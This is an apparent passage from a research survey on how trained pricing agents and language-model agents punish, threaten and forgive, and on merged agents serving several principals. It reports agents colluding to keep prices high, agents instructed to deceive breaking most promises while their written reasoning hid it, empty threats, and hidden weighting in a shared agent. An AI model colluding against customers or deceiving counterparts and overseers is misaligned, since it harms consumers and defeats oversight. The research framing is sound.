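Neural-network agents may learn more genuine punishments. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained agents that could charge any price within a range, using only about 50,000 rounds. A one-round undercut was unprofitable in 36% of his tests, and he found punishment in all of those runs. The rival responded by cutting its price for one round, and then both agents gradually raised their prices.

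"Every run" covers only the simulations Frick kept, which were those where undercutting wasn't profitable. Punishment is the most likely reason for that, so finding it in all of them isn't surprising. He also found punishments in about a fifth of the simulations he excluded, but they were too weak to deter undercutting. Where undercutting was profitable, he reports typical gains of hundredths of a percent or less, far below 17.5%. But he averaged the gain from a single undercut over 100 rounds, which would make almost any such gain look small.

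Still, some of Frick's evidence suggests that his agents do more than return automatically to their earlier prices. In the run he examined most closely, prices recovered after a small deviation, but after a large one both agents settled at a second resting point near the competitive price, so their response depended on the size of the deviation. Frick also repeated the undercut for five rounds, and 83% of the deviations that were unprofitable over one round remained unprofitable. He didn't compute the best possible deviation or pair agents from different runs, so nobody yet knows whether his agents would pass the two tests that the simpler agents failed.

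Punishment is easier to identify in a simpler market. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents learned *win-stay lose-shift*. An agent with this strategy charges a high price if both sellers did in the last round, punishes an undercut with a low price, and returns to the high price once both have charged the low one.

Den Boer and colleagues measured how often this happens when the sellers have only two prices. An agent with one round of memory has 16 possible policies, few enough to check every pair. In 1,000 simulations, both agents learned win-stay lose-shift in 41% of cases and grim trigger in 2.4%. About 53% ended with policies that weren't in equilibrium, though many of these may have produced high prices. They also showed that policies without a reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the price pattern Calvano and colleagues observed.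 Q-learning can therefore produce real deterrents, but neither high prices nor a price war is enough to show that it has done so in a particular case.

Chica and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, high prices persist even when no seller has ever punished another. If all sellers charge the high price throughout the exploration phase, none of them learns that undercutting is profitable, so they keep charging it. The same process can instead leave them charging the competitive price. The proof relies on one unlikely sequence of events, so it doesn't show that such collusion is common.

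### Removing the punishment

If threats hold prices up, prices should fall when agents can no longer make threats. Sivachandran and Paleja developed a training method that comes close to testing this. Their model of collusion as a penal code is, as they acknowledge, an assumption based on the results of Calvano and colleagues and not something they have proved. Their method lowers an agent's reward when its behaviour depends on whether the other agent has defected:

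training reward = profit − λ × distance

The distance is half the sum, over all prices, of the absolute difference between the agent's probability of charging that price after a defection and its probability of charging it after cooperation. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that ignores the past. The weight λ sets how much the agent loses by retaliating.

The penalty reduced collusion only partly. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that two agents can avoid it by always charging the monopoly price, whatever the other does. They therefore added five invented records to each agent's training every 100 rounds, in which the agent had undercut its rival and met no retaliation. These records had little effect on their own, but combined with the penalty they lowered the collusion index from 0.88 to almost zero.

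Neither explanation fits these results perfectly. The penalty should have been enough if threats alone were holding prices up, and the invented experiences should have been enough if the agents had merely failed to notice that undercutting is profitable. Both causes may have contributed. The penalty may also have been too weak. The theorem that it removes punishment requires λ to be at least the full range of profits, which is about 1 on the scale used, but this comparison set λ to 0.2.

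The penalty could also miss some punishments. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that pricing agents can learn to punish themselves, regardless of the rival's actions. A test that measures only how an agent responds to its rival would not detect this. Self-punishment also makes the one-round undercut harder to interpret. The cheater returns to its learned policy afterwards, so some of its loss may come from its own low prices rather than from the rival's actions.

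### Deterring people

Even a punishment that makes cheating unprofitable may fail to deter the people who face it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) ran a market experiment with 300 participants, most of whom could let a trained agent set or suggest their prices. The agent used win-stay lose-shift and no longer learned. Two sellers that both charged the monopoly price earned 120 each per round. A seller that undercut the agent earned 180, but the agent cooperated again only after a round in which each could earn only 30. With a 95% chance of another round, a seller that undercut at every opportunity would average about 107 per round, less than the 120 from cooperating.

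Participants undercut the agent anyway, and those who used it as an adviser often overrode its suggestions. By the last of five games, prices were lower in the groups with access to the agent than in the group without it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the threat, because participants also chose whether to use the agent. But it shows that calculating the payoff from cheating can't replace testing an agent with the counterparts it will meet.

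Timing also affects whether agents collude. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two sellers change their prices at different times and compared how trained and untrained agents reacted to undercutting. When the sellers' moves no longer coincided, agents that knew only their rival's average price since their own last move colluded much less, while agents that could see the current price still colluded. Similarly, the depot's agents might deter each other in a simulation where both book at the same moment, but not in practice, where each sees the other's bookings late or only as a daily total.

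### A checklist

The following checks apply to any trained agent that seems to punish defection.

1. Switch learning off and force a single defection. The response should lower the counterpart's payoff by more than the defection raised it.
2. Force a harmless change and a helpful one as well. If the agent responds to these in the same way, it may still deter cheating, but it will also punish partners who meant no harm.
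3. Run the same tests on untrained agents. Whatever they do too is no evidence that training taught the agent to punish.
4. Search for the most profitable way to cheat over any number of rounds. With a small table of situations, dynamic programming gives the exact answer. With a neural network, the tester can train a new agent against the frozen one, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in Coins. If the new agent finds a way to profit from cheating, the deterrent has failed. If it doesn't, a better search might still succeed.
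5. Replace the punishment with continued cooperation and let the counterpart learn again. If it still doesn't cheat, something other than the punishment is keeping it cooperative.
6. Pair the agent with partners from other training runs and other developers, and with people if it will deal with people. Check whether they agree on what counts as cooperation before blaming a failure on weak deterrence.
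7. Repeat the tests with the delays and gaps in information that the agent will face in use.
8. Find out who else the cooperation affects. A pricing agent that passes the other seven checks is good at keeping prices high, and its customers pay for that.

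## How language-model agents threaten, punish and forgive

The pricing agents could learn about punishment only by playing one game. A language model is trained on text about tit-for-tat, cartels and revenge before it makes its first move, and a designer can tell it in one sentence to punish defectors. Since late 2025, researchers have tested language-model agents in many of the games described above. Most of the experiments use fairly small models that anyone can download. The newest models tested are OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

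### Paying to punish

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) reports on agents built on six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model playing the public goods game of Herrmann and colleagues. The rules were those of the human experiment. Four players each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token put in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In the version with punishment, an agent could assign up to ten points to each of the others after seeing their contributions. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the target wasn't told who had assigned it.

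According to the figures Teo uses, the option to punish raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the agents' contributions at every size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
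| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The targeting slope is how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it had contributed. A positive slope means more generous agents received more punishment, as in the cities with high antisocial punishment. Three of the six model sizes showed this pattern, and only the largest model mainly punished low contributors.

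Poorly targeted punishment doesn't fully explain the result. An agent gains 0.6 by keeping a token and loses 3 for each punishment point it receives, so 0.2 points per token kept would cancel the gain. If the slope is measured in punishment points, the largest model punished slightly more harshly than that, and free-riding no longer raised an agent's payoff. Its agents still contributed a little less than they did without punishment.

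Teo also tested for revenge and found that the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next was close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12. But the published prompt for the punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions, so the agents had no record of earlier punishments. Stronger evidence against revenge is that two of the three model sizes that punished generous contributors did so in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo treats the results on whom agents punished as provisional because they changed with model size and prompt wording. Calling the points a "fee" or a "deduction" instead of punishment had no consistent effect on contributions.

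In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran almost the same game in August with twelve open models from several developers. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by about half the endowment. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84), though it's unclear which caused the other. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

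In Bin Tareaf's experiment, there was little free-riding for punishment to correct. Even without punishment, eight of eleven models contributed more than three quarters of their endowment in the last round, whereas people's contributions usually decline over the rounds. Teo's agents had more room to improve, so his result is stronger evidence that these models don't respond to punishment as people do. Neither study included a leading commercial model.

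Punishment can also wipe out the gains from greater cooperation. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, mixed four larger open models in a ten-round game with punishment. Letting the agents exchange messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum but cut average payoffs from 184 to 128. Free-riding only moves tokens from one agent to another, and higher contributions increase the total, so the loss must come from punishment. When the researchers raised the multiplier on the pot from 1.6 to 4, agents with messages contributed everything and payoffs rose slightly. With four players, though, a multiplier of 4 returns each contributed token in full to its contributor, so agents no longer gained anything by free-riding.

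Models trained to reason at length may be harder to keep cooperative in groups. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that traditional models contributed 69–94% in public goods games with costly sanctions. OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed 27–63%, and their written reasoning included explicit arguments for free-riding.

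### Retaliation

With only two agents, reasoning models look better suited to deterrence, because some of them retaliate. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against fixed strategies, some generous and others extortionate, meaning that they took advantage of a partner's cooperation. An agent that deters exploitation should cooperate much less with the extortionate strategies.

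Two of the three reasoning models cooperated less with extortionate partners than with generous ones, Qwen3-8B by 53 percentage points and a version of DeepSeek-R1 by 33. The third, Olmo, hardly distinguished between them, and nor did the two models trained mainly to follow instructions. One of those two, Llama 3.1, was more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation, so a counterpart could exploit such an agent indefinitely.

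Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the game. The gap between its cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones then grew from 53 to 80 points. The same reminder didn't help Llama. Qwen3-8B evidently could adapt its play to its partner but often reasoned about one round at a time.

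Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested how an agent built on Gemini Pro responds to a sudden betrayal. In their game, two firms choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price for both. If each maximises its own profit in a single round, both produce 5 units and earn 25. They earn 28.1 each if both produce only 3.75, and the agents learned to do this within five rounds without communicating.

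In round 6, the researchers made the opponent produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The agent responded by raising its output to 5. In round 7, they made the opponent cut its output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75.

The agent's response was mild. Its most profitable output against an opponent producing 5.625 was about 4.7, so producing 5 cost it only about 0.1 in profit. The agent returned to ordinary competition, much like Friedman's punishment, rather than trying to do as much damage as possible. The opponent's concession cost more than the agent's retaliation. At an output of 2.5, the opponent earned 6.2 less than under cooperation, while cheating on a cooperator for one round gains at most 3.5. The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have forgiven an opponent that cheated and then simply went back to 3.75.

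It is also a single demonstration, and the researchers may have prompted the behaviour. The prompt they published for their other game tells agents to match a cooperative opponent and to punish one that exploits them. The agent also showed less restraint as the game neared its known end, producing more and then maximising its own profit in the last round.

### Talking their way back to cooperation

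*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied recovery from mistakes. In its November 2026 experiment, pairs of Gemma 3 agents with 12 billion parameters played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing how long the game would last. The software flipped each chosen move with 10% probability, so an agent couldn't tell whether a defection was deliberate. In half the games, the agents could also send each other non-binding messages.

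In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to see how its partner would react. The two then took turns retaliating, each returning to cooperation just as the other defected, and both defected from round 20 until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in the next round.

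Across all games, agents told only to maximise their own payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05–0.14) without messages and 0.22 (0.18–0.27) with them. If the probability is the same in every round, an agent takes about eleven rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages, and between four and five with them. Messages helped these agents resume cooperation, as the punishment signal did for learning tit-for-tat, but did not require a protocol designed in advance.

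The method relies on honesty. Agents told to maximise their own payoff broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents told to deceive broke 84%. When deceivers played in pairs, their partners stopped trusting them and both players did badly. In groups of four that shared a common resource, a victim couldn't withhold cooperation from the deceiver without also withholding it from the others. Messages in these groups raised a lone deceiver's payoff from 3.9 to 7.9 a round and lowered that of its three companions from 2.0 to 1.2.

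In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies in the newest models, tested between August and October 2026. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and made one more move. The table shows how often each agent cooperated in that move when the first agent had apologised.

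| Model | After one-sided defection: defector | After one-sided defection: victim | After mutual defection: apologiser | After mutual defection: other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

After mutual defection, two copies of GPT-5.5 or of Gemini almost always returned to cooperation together. When only one copy had defected, it nearly always returned to cooperation, but with Gemini the other copy still defected more than half the time. This could be retaliation, or the other copy may not have expected the defector to cooperate.

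Mistral often defected after apologising. After mutual defection, it cooperated 94% of the time when it had not apologised, about twice as often as when it had. It also apologised after its opponent had exploited it. In the 30 trials of this kind without any earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected.

In a second experiment, an apologising agent could offer compensation by taking over some of the other's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini offered compensation after a one-sided defection, mutual cooperation followed, but not with Claude or Mistral. The transfer changed only the score of a round the researchers had made up, and the game ended after one more move. The agents also chose when to apologise and compensate, so the comparison doesn't show that doing so caused the cooperation.

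### Threats announced in advance

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a language-model version of grim trigger. Four agents share a resource such as a fishery for up to twelve rounds, talking before each round and then deciding how much to take. The researchers gave one agent a plan for one of six uncooperative behaviours, including greed, deception, threats and punishment.

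In the sample plan for punishment, the agent announces that if anyone ever takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 in every later round. For six rounds, it takes no more than 8 itself. In round 7, another agent takes 15, and the first agent takes 40 a round from then on.

Groups of fully cooperative agents built on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini kept the resource going for all twelve rounds. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted 6.0 and 5.2 rounds respectively, averaged across six uncooperative behaviours. Punishment was the least destructive of the six, which Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute to its starting only after a violation. This doesn't show that the threat deterred anyone. Testing that would require comparing how often the other agents overused the resource with and without the warning.

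The threat is also badly designed for a shared resource. Taking 40 units a round hurts the two agents that kept to the limit as much as the one that broke it. The plan depends on collecting 40 units in each of the last six rounds, but according to a plan for greed in the same study, taking only 25 a round would exhaust the resource by round 7. If the punishment destroys the resource, the agents can't go back to sharing it, even if the punisher is willing to forgive.

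Models also make threats without being scripted to, but often don't follow through. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and consistently failed to act on them. Claude made 34 and followed through more closely, but its threats succeeded only slightly more often, 29% of the time against 27%. Claude made too few threats for this comparison to rule out a benefit from credibility. The success rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

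### How much depends on the prompt

Small changes in how a prompt is presented can affect cooperation more than any of the punishments. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues told pairs of agents to be strategic and maximise their payoffs, and varied only the layout of this text. Over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98% of moves when the text was a plain paragraph and in 23% when it was a descriptive bulleted list.

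| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Wording of the game's instructions | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Format of the record of past moves | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

The table gives the largest shift in cooperation in percentage points. Some of the smaller figures, including the 14, could be due to chance. Against fixed opponents, the change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, so the agents' reactions to each other nearly tripled the effect. These reactions also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, though by less, while DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive when it played against itself.

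Bin Tareaf found similar weaknesses in open models. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered it by 99 points. But only 8 of 71 changes that kept the information the same had a significant effect, compared with 56 of 111 that changed what the agents were told. Most layout changes are harmless, but a designer can't know in advance which ones are. Ye, Cao and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), that claims from such simulations should be no stronger than the checks that support them.

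Models may also play a textbook game the usual way even when its payoffs have changed. Bin Tareaf altered the Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating was always the better move, but three of ten models still defected in the last round, as theory predicts for the standard game. He also altered the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can punish a low offer by rejecting it. In his version, rejecting an offer paid the responder 40, so it should have turned down anything less. Only one of the twelve models, a reasoning model, used that threshold. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which put its threshold close to people's in the original game. An agent that punishes convincingly in a familiar game may be repeating what people do, and could misjudge a charging depot with unfamiliar payoffs.

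Experience from short games can mislead agents too. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play brief dilemmas first and gave them written lessons from those games. In a longer game, these agents averaged a payoff of 154, compared with 212 for agents without this preparation. One DeepSeek agent cited the lessons as a reason to defect from the first round. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice, the average payoff was 251, so it was the content of the lessons that lowered the payoff. An agent that keeps notes on past counterparts could also carry its suspicion over to a new one.

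Some findings recur across models. Two studies found that the option to punish often lowers contributions, although both relied heavily on Qwen models. Models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google have all made threats, apologies or promises that didn't match their next move, though Google's had been instructed to deceive. Models differ in whom they punish, whether they retaliate, how readily they forgive and how they behave at the end of a game. Teo's largest model contributed 2 to 3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but almost never cut its contribution when told that a round was the last. Yao and colleagues' Gemini agent, in contrast, started defecting before the final round.

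### Describing a punishment and being bound to it

A language model can explain grim trigger correctly and still not play it. Nothing in these experiments binds a model to its threats. Prompting an agent to punish makes punishment more likely, but the counterpart usually can't see the prompt, and the layout results show how easily the same instruction can lead to different behaviour.

Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that their deceptive agents' private reasoning gave no sign of whether they would keep a promise. A classifier that read the model's internal activity told the two cases apart perfectly, though it had only 25 examples of agents that meant to keep their word. The classifier also read this activity at the moment the agent announced its move, so it would give a counterpart little or no warning.

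Kulshreshtha and colleagues got much closer to a binding threat by having separate software plan every round and put the plan into the agent's instructions. Human reviewers recognised the intended punishment in all five runs they checked. A designer could go further by leaving the decision to punish to ordinary code, so that the language model only negotiates and explains. The counterpart could then inspect the code with the commitment methods described earlier. If the model decides when to punish, the tests for pricing agents also apply to it, and the tester should repeat them with the instructions reworded, reordered and reformatted.

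## Replacing two agents with one that serves both

When Clifton's 2020 agenda appeared on an online forum, a commenter suggested that the two principals could instead build one agent that maximises their joint welfare function. This *merged agent* would have no counterpart to punish, and it might be simpler to build than two agents that must learn when to cooperate and when to retaliate. The commenter thought the main difficulty would be agreeing on the welfare function, especially if one principal knows things the other doesn't. Clifton replied that the idea was worth exploring, but that logistics and politics might be obstacles to building a single agent, so it seemed more robust to work out how separate agents can cooperate.

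### What a merged agent does

A merged agent in the example game chooses both moves, so it can pick any cell of the payoff table. If it maximises the sum of payoffs, it plays C for both sides, because mutual cooperation has the highest total. It does this even in a single round and however impatient the principals are. It also has no counterpart whose moves it could misread.

Giving two separate agents nearly the same goal doesn't achieve this, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if the parts are equal. Both get 9 if both choose 7, but an agent that chooses 6 against a 7 gets 10. At every lower level above 0, an agent also gains by choosing one level below the other.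 In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2. With enough quality levels, both still choose the lowest quality however small the bonus is compared with the range of quality. A merged agent that maximised the sum of the two payoffs would choose 7 for both parts.

### Weights when the principals share beliefs

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi describes what a merged agent should maximise. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate it for an agent that acts over time. If the principals have the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

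w₁ × (expected payoff of principal 1) + w₂ × (expected payoff of principal 2)

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1 and never change.

The proof represents each policy as a point on a graph, with one principal's expected payoff along each axis. Because the agent can choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape without dents. Any point on its upper-right edge therefore lies on a straight line with the whole shape on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

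The theorem doesn't determine which weights are fair. A policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work. In the example game, mutual cooperation scores 3 whatever the weights are, while letting the row side exploit the column side scores 5 × w₁. The merged agent therefore cooperates only if both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, it makes one principal exploit the other.

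Even the right weights may not pick out the right policy. In the depot's two-schedule game, schedule B gives the companies 4 and 1, and schedule S gives them 2 each. The Nash function is highest for a fair coin toss between the two, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average. The coin toss is optimal only with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, but B and S also score 2 with those weights, so the agent has no reason to choose the coin toss over either schedule. If the row company's weight were slightly higher, the agent would always use B. The companies would have to write the coin toss into the policy themselves.

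Like the utilitarian sum, fixed weights don't account for what each side could get without an agreement. Critch lists both problems as unsolved and suggests adjusting the payoffs slightly so that the edge of the shape curves and each pair of weights selects a single point.

### Weights when they disagree about the world

Fixed weights stop being efficient when the principals have different beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must then do two things. It has to judge each principal's expected payoff by that principal's own beliefs, and it has to shift the weights as evidence comes in:

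current weight of principal i ∝ initial weight × probability that principal i gave to what the agent has observed.

Suppose the two companies start with equal weights. The row company thinks there is an 80% chance of rain on the first day, and the column company thinks the chance is 20%. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 4. The calculation has the same form as Bayesian updating, but it changes how much each company's interests count as well as how much the agent trusts each company's forecasts.

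The merged agent in effect settles a bet between the two companies. After rain, the row company has 80% of the weight, above the 60% threshold, so in the example game the agent plays D for the row side and C for the column side. The row company then gets 5 and the column company gets 0. After a dry day, the payoffs are reversed. Beforehand, each company expects 0.8 × 5 = 4, so both prefer the bet to steady cooperation, which would give them 3 each.

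Critch and Russell give a similar example with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it in half. No agent with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

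These bets can reduce the total payoff. In the example game, the companies receive a total of 5 whether or not it rains, when they could have had 6. Both expect to gain only because each thinks the other is wrong. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the companies pooled their evidence and agreed on a 50% chance of rain, each would expect only 2.5 from the bet, and they would prefer to cooperate. Critch suggests that principals could trade information before fixing the policy, with one perhaps accepting a lower weight in exchange for the other's information.

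### Would the loser stay?

Suppose the companies disagree only about the first day's rain, so the weights stay at 4 to 1 permanently. The column company then gets 0 in every round. If it withdrew and deployed its own agent, it could get 1 a round from mutual defection. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their result can lead to successful agreements only if the principals still uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

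The row company could hold the column company to the contract by threatening to attack if it withdrew, since −2 is worse than 0. But then the companies would still depend on the punishment that the merged agent was meant to replace. A court could enforce the contract instead, or each company could leave a deposit. With δ = 0.9, an extra 1 every round forever is worth 10, so the deposit would have to be at least 10. The depot owner could also accept bookings only from the merged agent, which would make withdrawal pointless.

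Another option is a smaller bet. After rain, the agent could exploit the column side in two rounds out of three and cooperate in the third. The row company would then average 4.33 and the column company 1, which is no less than it could get by leaving, so nobody would have to force the loser to stay. Beforehand, each company would expect 0.8 × 4.33 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.67, which is less than the 4 from the full bet but more than 3.

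### Threats at the negotiating table

If two principals replace their agents with one that serves both, they no longer have agents that can threaten each other. But they first have to agree on what the shared agent should maximise, and each may threaten the other while they negotiate.

In 1953, John Nash extended his bargaining theory to such cases. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Suppose they have 10 to divide and would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement. Maximising (x − d₁) × (10 − x − d₂) gives party 1

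x = 5 + (d₁ − d₂) / 2.

If both parties would get 0 without an agreement, they receive 5 each. If party 1 can reduce party 2's payoff to −4 at no loss to itself, party 1 gets 7 and party 2 gets 3. A party's share rises by half a unit for each unit of harm it can threaten, and falls by half a unit for each unit it would lose by carrying out the threat. A threat therefore increases a party's share if carrying it out would hurt the other party more than the one making it.

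An attack in the example game meets this condition, because it leaves the attacker with −1 and a target that doesn't attack with −2. Suppose the companies can divide the 6 from mutual cooperation as they like by paying each other. If both can attack, both threaten to. The threats cancel out and each company still gets 3, although a breakdown in the talks would now leave them with −3 each instead of 1. If only the row company can attack, the disagreement point is −1 for the row company and −2 for the column company, so the row company gets 3.5 and the column company gets 2.5. The row company's ability to attack therefore earns it an extra 0.5 in every round, even though the merged agent never attacks.

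Nash's theory assumes that the threats are binding. Without a commitment, the column company could ignore the row company's threat to attack.

Excluding threats from the disagreement point can make a bargaining rule resistant to them. The table shows how the choice of disagreement point affects the division when only the row company can attack.

| Disagreement point | Payoffs without agreement | Division of the 6 |
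|---|---|---|
| What the companies would earn without making threats | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| What they would earn if the row company carried out its threat | −1, −2 | 3.5, 2.5 |
| What each can guarantee itself | 1, −2 | 4.5, 1.5 |

Clifton's two suggested estimates of the disagreement point correspond roughly to the first and last rows. The row company gains most when the guaranteed payoffs are the disagreement point, because they reflect the harm it could do but not what it would lose by doing it. Designers who want to discourage threats should therefore avoid using the guaranteed payoffs this way, although they are easy to compute.

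A threat-resistant rule has to distinguish threats from legitimate alternatives. One test is whether a party would still take the action if it couldn't influence the other side. A company with a charger elsewhere would use it anyway, but no company would jam the booking system except to put pressure on the other.

The larger problem is that the companies can bargain over the rule itself, and a company that can do damage has reason to reject it. The rule also fails if the row company has already committed to its threat, because the column company would then have to choose between 2.5 and −2.

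In his agenda, Clifton proposes a more careful commitment, in which a party promises to carry out its threat only if the other rejects a specified division. If both parties calculate that division the same way, neither has to carry out its threat. He calls this brittle, because it fails if the parties use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs differently. Bargaining over several rounds of offers might be less brittle.

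### Misreports, hidden weights and outsiders

Principals can also gain by lying about what they could earn alone. In the formula for dividing 10, a principal that overstates this amount by 2 gets an extra 1. If both overstate, they may lose the agreement. Suppose each could earn 4 alone, so an agreement would gain them 2 in total. If both claim 6, their claims add up to 12 and no division of 10 satisfies them.

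Critch lists this as an unsolved problem for merged agents and adds that principals may misstate their beliefs too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem has no complete solution in an ordinary sale. If only the buyer and seller know what the item is worth to each of them, and it is uncertain who values it more, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy produces a sale in exactly the cases where both could gain. An agent that learns preferences by watching its principals doesn't avoid the problem. For example, if the depot's merged agent favoured the company with more vans waiting, either company could send empty vans to queue.

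Each company also has to check that the agent gives that company's interests the agreed weight, and observing the agent's decisions may not be enough. In the example game, an agent that secretly gives the row company a weight of 0.59 behaves exactly like one with equal weights, because both always cooperate. If the row company's gain from exploiting the column company rose from 5 to 5.5, the biased agent would exploit it, since 0.59 × 5.5 is more than 3, while the fair agent would still cooperate.

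A merged agent is easier to check than two separate agents in one respect, because both principals can help build it. But if it is a large neural network, even its builders may be unable to tell from its parameters how much weight it gives each principal's interests. A mistake in a merged agent also affects both principals at once, and neither has an agent of its own to resist it.

People outside the agreement may also lose. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that we generally want firms to compete on price, and that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems. The pricing agents described earlier had to learn to keep prices high without an agreement. A merged agent that maximised two sellers' joint profit would keep them high from the start, without price wars. The sellers could give customers a weight in its objective, since Critch and Russell's theorem extends to any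 number of principals, but they have little reason to do so unless a regulator requires it.

Critch warns that a merged agent might still be vulnerable to extortion by outsiders who can copy or simulate it.

Whether merging is worth these problems depends on what happens if the principals keep separate agents. Critch and Russell consider two nations that might otherwise race to build powerful military AI, with less time to make it safe. A shared system with imperfect weights could still be better for both than a race. The case for merging is weaker at the depot, where two ordinary agents that punish briefly already get close to full cooperation.

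### Letting two agents fight on paper

Principals who can't agree on a merged agent can keep their own agents and reduce the damage when they clash.

One way is to let both agents use a shared mediator. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a system in which each agent chooses a move and may delegate it to the mediator, which can replace it with something better for everyone who delegates. If both agents submit D and delegate, the mediator can play C for both, which gives them 3 each instead of 1. An agent that plays D without delegating gets only 1, so it has no reason not to delegate. In two-player games, an agent never loses by delegating a move instead of playing it directly. A mediator that punishes agents for not delegating is riskier, because the punishment may also hurt the agents that do delegate. If several outcomes improve on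 the submitted moves, somebody still has to decide which one the mediator should choose.

A *safe Pareto improvement* requires less agreement. It is a change to the way agents interact that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played. Clifton describes one example, a simulated conflict. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each. The first has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 2 by fighting, so they can expect 5 and 1 from a war. If both instead trust a simulator that gives the first country the same 70% chance, and accept its result, they can expect 7 and 3 because they avoid the losses from fighting.

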